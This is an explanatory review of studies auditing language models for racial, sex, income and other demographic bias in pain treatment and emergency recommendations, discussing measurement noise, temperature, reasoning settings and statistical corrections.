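False beliefs about biology may be part of the cause. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) describes a 2016 experiment by Hoffman and colleagues with White medical students and residents. Half of the trainees accepted untrue claims about how Black and White bodies differ. Those trainees gave a Black patient lower pain ratings and made less accurate treatment recommendations.

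The evidence on sex is more mixed. Among emergency patients with abdominal pain and similar pain scores, 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid, and the women waited longer. But in an experiment with simulated patients with back pain, only female clinicians were more inclined to recommend antidepressants and mental health referrals for women than for men.

A model trained on these doctors' notes, or on text by people who share the false beliefs, might rate a Black patient's pain lower and suggest a weaker drug. The human evidence doesn't support one clear prediction for women.

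### The first test of language models on pain

Q-Pain is a set of 55 short cases about cancer pain, other acute and chronic pain, and pain after surgery. A clinician wrote 50 of them so that the right answer was to offer an opioid. Logé and colleagues gave each of these 50 cases to GPT-2 and GPT-3 in eight versions, one for each combination of four races and two sexes, with a matching first name and pronouns. Each prompt began with three solved examples about patients whose race and sex were not stated.

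Logé and colleagues recorded the probability that each model gave to "No", meaning no opioid, rather than counting the models' answers. For GPT-3, the average was lowest for White men, at 24.8%, and highest for Black women, at 26.6%. They describe Black women as 7% more likely to be refused pain relief, which is correct as a ratio, but the gap is only 1.8 percentage points. The probability of "No" was below 50% in every case, so software that always picked the likelier answer would have offered every patient an opioid. Software that picked answers at random in proportion to their probabilities would have refused opioids to about 18 more patients per 1,000 among Black women than among White men.

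The gap was small but consistent across cases. Of the 28 possible pairs among the eight groups, 13 still differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons.

GPT-2 instead mostly put Asian men at a disadvantage, which does not match the human disparity. The gap between Asian and Hispanic men was probably between 1.8 and 4.3 percentage points. Both models sometimes used the wrong name for the patient, mostly when the name was Asian, so unfamiliar names may explain part of the result for Asian men.

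GPT-2 and GPT-3 are base models, so these differences must come from pretraining or from how the models responded to the prompt, not from post-training. But if the models had simply learned doctors' habits from the web, both should have disadvantaged the same groups.

### Emergency cases with 32 patient backgrounds

Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* describes a much larger experiment on nine models in use by 2025. Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave the models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds but the same clinical details. They collected more than 1.7 million recommendations and published the results in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025.

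The models recommended advanced scans such as CT and MRI more often for high-income patients, and more often advised no further testing for low-income patients. The largest differences were in mental health assessments, which the models recommended about six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ subgroups as for other groups, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. The models also directed Black and homeless patients more often towards urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment. These patterns appeared in all nine models and remained after correction for multiple comparisons.

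Some extra care could be reasonable. A homeless patient may have nowhere to recover and no easy way to return for a check-up, which is a good reason to treat a problem sooner. A sixfold difference in mental health assessments is much harder to justify when the symptoms are identical. An unnecessary assessment also takes time and may lead staff to look for a psychiatric explanation of a physical illness.

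Random variation can't explain differences this large and consistent. Omar's team also ran 100 cases five times on each model and found no significant difference between the repetitions. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues point out in *Instability Floors* (2026) that this check doesn't measure how often individual answers change. If ten patients lose a scan on the second run and ten others gain one, the total stays the same. The Mount Sinai results are therefore strong evidence about averages, but they don't show that a patient's background caused any particular recommendation.

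They also give little evidence about the source of the bias. A pattern across nine finished models suggests a cause common to their developers, possibly web text or similar post-training methods.

### How often a model disagrees with itself

Bellibatlu and colleagues directly measured the noise floor, which is how much a model's decisions vary when the case stays the same. They used a program called FairMedAgent, which takes a model through the stages of an emergency visit: triage, ordering tests, reading the results, prescribing and writing up the case. They ran each of 16 invented cases ten times without changes, or six times for one model, and compared every pair of runs on six yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to admit the patient.

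| Model | Decisions that differed between two identical runs | Least stable decision |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 2.5% | Caution about controlled drugs |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 6.7% | Caution about controlled drugs |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.7% | Caution about controlled drugs |
| Mistral 7B | 9.5% | High urgency at triage |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.5% | High urgency at triage |
| Phi-3 Mini | 23.7% | Referral |

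For Claude Haiku 4.5, the rate of disagreement between runs ranged from 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care to 17.9% for caution about controlled drugs, such as opioids. The prompt gave no criteria for that caution, so some of the instability may come from a vague question. Of the 96 combinations of case and decision, 75 had the same outcome in all ten runs.

A single noise floor therefore can't serve for every model or every decision. It also can't show that a model is fair. If the model says yes to a patient with probability *p*, two runs will differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). When the researcher changes the patient's race between the runs,

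expected share of changed answers = average of the two noise floors + (difference in probability)²

Suppose a model offers an opioid to White patients 50% of the time and to otherwise identical Black patients 40% of the time. If the model is asked twice about the same patient, its answers will differ 50% of the time for White patients and 48% of the time for Black patients, so the average noise floor is 49%. Changing the patient's race adds the square of the gap in offer rates (0.1² = 0.01), which raises the share of answers that differ to 50%. A researcher who compares 50% with 49% will see almost no effect. The bias appears only in the net shift between the groups, because the model offers the drug to ten fewer Black patients in every 100.

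Lowering the temperature, the setting for randomness, can reduce noise. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token. This eliminated disagreement between repeated answers in three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer, and reduced it from 23.8% to 2.7% in the fourth, Phi-3 Mini. An OpenAI model that they accessed through another company's servers still gave inconsistent answers about 2% of the time. A server processes many users' requests together, and the batch size can slightly change the rounding in its calculations.

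Testing at temperature zero can also exaggerate or hide a difference between patients. A model with a 49% probability of offering an opioid to one patient and 51% to another will treat them in opposite ways every time, while a model with probabilities of 10% and 40% will refuse both. On Q-Pain, for example, GPT-3's probabilities differed between groups but its most likely answer did not. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore recommend testing at the temperature the hospital will use. Taking the majority of five answers is another option, but it removed only 39% of Claude Haiku 4.5's noise, because the majority can still go either way when two answers are almost equally likely.

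### The same pain cases on 17 newer models

In November 2026, Young and Matthews repeated Q-Pain with current models and wrote six emergency cases, including a broken thigh bone, a migraine and a sickle cell crisis. They stated the patient's race and sex in half of the prompts and implied them with a name, such as DeShawn Jefferson or Emily Walsh, in the other half. The Q-Pain prompts with names kept the pronouns, so the patient's sex was still explicit. The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and chose a treatment.

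In an early trial, the cases included the patient's own pain rating, and the models copied that number in 61–100% of their answers. Copied ratings can't show whether a model is biased, so Young and Matthews replaced the patients' ratings with descriptions of behaviour, such as "pacing the room".

The researchers began with four open models and six cases of their own. After correction, no group's pain ratings or opioid recommendations differed significantly from those of White men. Google's Gemma 3 seemed to rate White men's pain slightly lower than everyone else's, but most of that difference came from one of the two White male names. Its average pain rating was 7.67 for Greg Baker, compared with 7.77 for Todd Walsh and 7.73–7.83 for the 14 other names. If the test had used only one name per group, this could have looked like a bias against White men.

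The main experiment covered 17 models in 24 configurations and produced 58,080 responses. Seventeen of the configurations answered the 50 Q-Pain cases, and all 24 answered the six newer ones. Young and Matthews made 1,386 comparisons, each between White men and another group. With so many tests, some will look significant by chance, so they used a correction that limits the expected share of false findings. After the correction, no difference was statistically significant.

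Six differences remained statistically significant under a less strict correction, which adjusted only for the seven comparisons within each configuration and outcome. All six favoured Black patients and came from prompts that stated race. Four were differences in pain ratings of 0.15 to 0.17 points, too small to matter to a patient. In the other two, which were larger, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning on offered an opioid about ten percentage points more often to Black men and to Black women than to White men. The clinician who wrote Q-Pain would have offered one in every case, so if these differences are real, the model undertreated White men.

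The evidence of equal treatment is much stronger for pain ratings than for opioids. On Q-Pain, Young and Matthews ruled out a difference of more than a quarter of a point in 237 of 238 comparisons of pain ratings. For the decision to offer an opioid, they ruled out a difference of more than ten percentage points in 229 of 238 comparisons, but more than five points in only 170. The four-model experiment could not rule out gaps of about 20 points. A hospital would want to know about a five-point gap, so these results don't prove that the models offer opioids equally.

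Some of the equal results are also less informative than they look. Llama 3.3 70B offered an opioid to every White man when the prompt stated race and sex, so it couldn't have offered one more often to anyone else. On the six newer cases, the small Llama 3.2 gave each case one pain rating and never varied it. The models also had to answer in a rigid format with one sentence of explanation, which left little room for remarks that might reveal a stereotype.

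Young and Matthews suggest that post-training removed the bias found in GPT-3. The small shift towards Black patients is consistent with this. It was weaker when only a name implied race, as we would expect if developers had trained the models to handle explicit mentions of race carefully. But GPT-3 differs from the 2026 models in much more than post-training. Running Q-Pain on the base and post-trained versions of Qwen3 would be an easy way to test the explanation.

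### The same patient at different settings

Treatment decisions varied far more between configurations than between patients within any one configuration. The table shows how ten configurations treated the same White men in the Q-Pain cases when the prompt stated race and sex.

| Configuration | Average pain rating | Offered an opioid | Recommended the high dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, 4-bit | 7.51 | 74% | 6% |
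| Gemma 3 12B, 16-bit | 7.51 | 76% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoning off | 7.59 | 97% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoning on | 7.96 | 84% | 8% |
| gpt-oss 120B, low reasoning effort | 7.65 | 97% | 36% |
| gpt-oss 120B, high reasoning effort | 8.06 | 89% | 16% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 7.59 | 97% | 26% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.61 | 91% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.30 | 95% | 50% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.73 | 99% | 93% |

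The share of responses that recommended the high dose ranged from 6% to 93%, although the average pain ratings were within a point of each other. The case writer preferred the low dose every time, but Logé and colleagues designed both doses to be acceptable, so a high dose isn't necessarily a mistake. Still, a model that nearly always chooses the high dose and one that almost never does can't both be responding well to the details of 50 patients. This is a bias towards one kind of answer, and a test that only compares groups of patients wouldn't detect it.

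Surprisingly, two models rated pain higher but recommended less opioid treatment when they reasoned more. With reasoning on, DeepSeek's pain ratings rose by almost 0.4 points, but it offered an opioid 9–13 percentage points less often. OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B also rated pain higher at high effort than at low effort, and it recommended the high dose 16–19 percentage points less often. On the six newer cases, by contrast, Qwen3.6 35B rated pain about 0.4 points lower with reasoning on, and it recommended a strong opioid 28–36 percentage points less often. Longer reasoning may reduce opioid recommendations by leaving more room to consider the drugs' risks, but Young and Matthews did not analyse the explanations.

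For DeepSeek and gpt-oss 120B, the researchers used the same model from the same provider and changed only the reasoning setting and the limit on the answer's length. These comparisons are therefore good evidence that a choice made after training can change what a patient is offered. Reasoning didn't clearly change how the models treated one group relative to another. One such change remained statistically significant after correction: DeepSeek's ratings of Black men relative to White men in prompts with names. But the ratings of several other groups moved the same way relative to White men, which suggests that the ratings of White men had shifted.

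Reasoning can also leave the user with no answer. All 70 invalid responses in the experiment came from configurations that used reasoning. In 46 of them, DeepSeek used all 6,000 of its allowed tokens before completing an answer. The failures showed no clear link to the patient's identity, but 70 failures are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

The effect of numeric precision is harder to interpret. Young and Matthews ran Gemma 3 12B on their own computer with 4 bits per parameter, and through a commercial provider with 16. The pain ratings were nearly identical, but the 16-bit version recommended the high dose 25 percentage points more often when the prompt stated race and sex, and 23 points more often when it used names. The two versions also ran on different software, which formatted the prompt differently, and any of these differences could have changed the recommended dose. To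 isolate the effect of precision, researchers would have to run both versions on the same computer with the same software and final prompt.

Whatever the cause, the result is another reason to test a compressed copy separately. Differences in model settings could also lead to unequal care between hospitals, even if each hospital's model is unbiased among that hospital's patients. For example, if poorer hospitals tend to run smaller or more compressed models, their patients could get systematically different advice.

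### Guessing a patient's sex

In *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested two other choices people make when using a model, the temperature and whether the instructions allow it to decline to answer. They wrote 50 cases in which the patient's sex should make no difference to the initial diagnosis. They ran GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek's chat model ten times on each case at temperatures of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0.

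The first task was to say whether the patient was male or female, although nothing in the case indicated which. The table shows the results at the middle temperature.

| Model | Chose "female" when forced to choose | Declined when allowed to |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 70% | 100% |
| DeepSeek | 61% | 58% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36% | 80% |

All four models labelled every psychiatry and rheumatology patient female and every cardiology patient male. However, the 50 cases covered 44 specialties, so at least 38 specialties had only one case. Ten identical answers to one case may reflect some detail of that patient rather than the specialty.

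Temperature hardly affected the guesses, but allowing the models to decline changed them completely. GPT-4o mini had the strongest tendency to choose "female", yet it declined every time when it had the option. Its associations had presumably not changed, since only the instructions were different. Allowing a model to decline is an easy improvement for any software that uses one to fill in missing patient details. The result is also a reason to be careful with tests that force a choice, such as the word lists that made models assign "compliant" and "non-compliant" to racial groups.

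For the last task, the prompt stated the patient's sex and asked for the five most likely diagnoses. Tsintsiper and colleagues combined the ten runs for each version into one list, then compared the male and female lists using the Jaccard index:

similarity = diagnoses on both lists / different diagnoses on either list

Two lists of five diagnoses that share four contain six different diagnoses in total, so their similarity is 4/6, or 0.67. At a temperature of 0.5, the lists for men and women differed by at least one diagnosis in 58% of cases for DeepSeek and Gemini, 66% for Claude and 78% for GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini's average similarity fell from 0.76 at the lowest temperature to 0.50 at the highest, or from roughly four shared diagnoses to roughly three.

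Tsintsiper and colleagues interpret this as sex bias that randomness amplifies, but showing that would require comparing two lists for the same sex, which their methods do not include. Two lists for men would also become less similar as the temperature rose, and the candidates for fifth place on a list are often nearly tied. Some of the differences may well be due to sex, since they remained at the lowest temperature, but the study doesn't show how many. The researchers could get a rough estimate from their existing data by splitting each patient's ten runs in half and comparing the halves.

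The study also concludes that the differences in diagnosis remain when models are allowed to decline to assign a patient's sex. It didn't test this, because the prompts that asked for diagnoses already stated the patient's sex.

### Why the audits disagree

The size of the effects explains some of the disagreement. GPT-3's gap between Black women and White men was 1.8 percentage points. Young and Matthews collected 150 answers per group from each configuration on Q-Pain, so a gap that size would amount to fewer than three answers. Their experiment would probably have missed it. Logé and colleagues could detect GPT-3's bias because they read the model's probabilities, which contain much more information than a single yes or no. Researchers could do the same today with the open models.

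The audits also covered different patients and decisions. The largest differences in the Mount Sinai experiment involved sexual orientation, housing and income, and mostly concerned scans and mental health. Young and Matthews varied only race and sex, and asked only about pain. The same model could produce both sets of results. In the UT Southwestern triage study, too, race had no consistent harmful effect, but a history of psychiatric emergencies did.

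Audits of bias in pain treatment can reach different results. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, which evaluated three Chinese models, found that Qwen's answers suggested women needed less pain medication than men. Young and Matthews found no such difference in the Qwen models they tested. Differences in the model version, the cases or the wording of the question could explain the discrepancy.

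The way a prompt conveys identity can also affect the results. Stating a patient's race may make a model more cautious, while a name can suggest age, class and region as well as race. Young and Matthews expected names to expose a bias that explicit labels hid, but they didn't find one. However, they cite a study of 14.8 million prompts in which different cues for the same group led to different conclusions about bias, sometimes in opposite directions. Results from names may therefore not apply to other cues, such as dialect, address or type of insurance.

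Results also depend on whether a model rates patients one at a time or has to choose between them. A model that considers two patients almost equally urgent can give both a score of 8, but when it has to pick one, a tiny preference can decide every case. Young and Matthews describe an audit of hiring, lending and medical triage in which the choice between rating and ranking affected the results about as much as the applicants' names did. A ranking test suits a hospital that will use a model to order a queue, but it exaggerates the preference of a model that will rate one patient at a time.

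Many audits report how often an answer changes without reporting the noise floor. For example, Young and Matthews found in an earlier triage study that swapping the patient's gender changed 9.9–43.8% of answers in five commercial models. Bellibatlu and colleagues measured noise floors of 2.5% to 23.7%. The two studies used different models and tasks, so subtracting one set of figures from the other would be meaningless, but noise could account for a large part of the lower rates in the triage study.

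The conclusion also depends on the statistical correction. Of the 1,386 differences in the November audit, 25 were significant at the usual threshold, six after correction within each configuration, and none after correction across the whole study. The strictest standard is sensible for a broad search with no specific prediction, but it makes a small, real bias in one model easier to miss. A hospital that plans to use DeepSeek with reasoning on should therefore test that configuration again with more cases.

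Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, reviewed 24 studies and found that 22 (92%) reported bias. They warn that studies with negative results often go unpublished, so the true share is probably lower.

Some tests are designed to find a model's worst behavior rather than its typical behavior. In *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026) built programs that adapt a prompt to each model's previous answers. These programs changed the model's recommendation in 81% of fairness tests. Such tests are useful for finding weaknesses before release, but the result doesn't mean that 81% of patients would get biased advice, because few patients will keep rewording a question until the answer changes.
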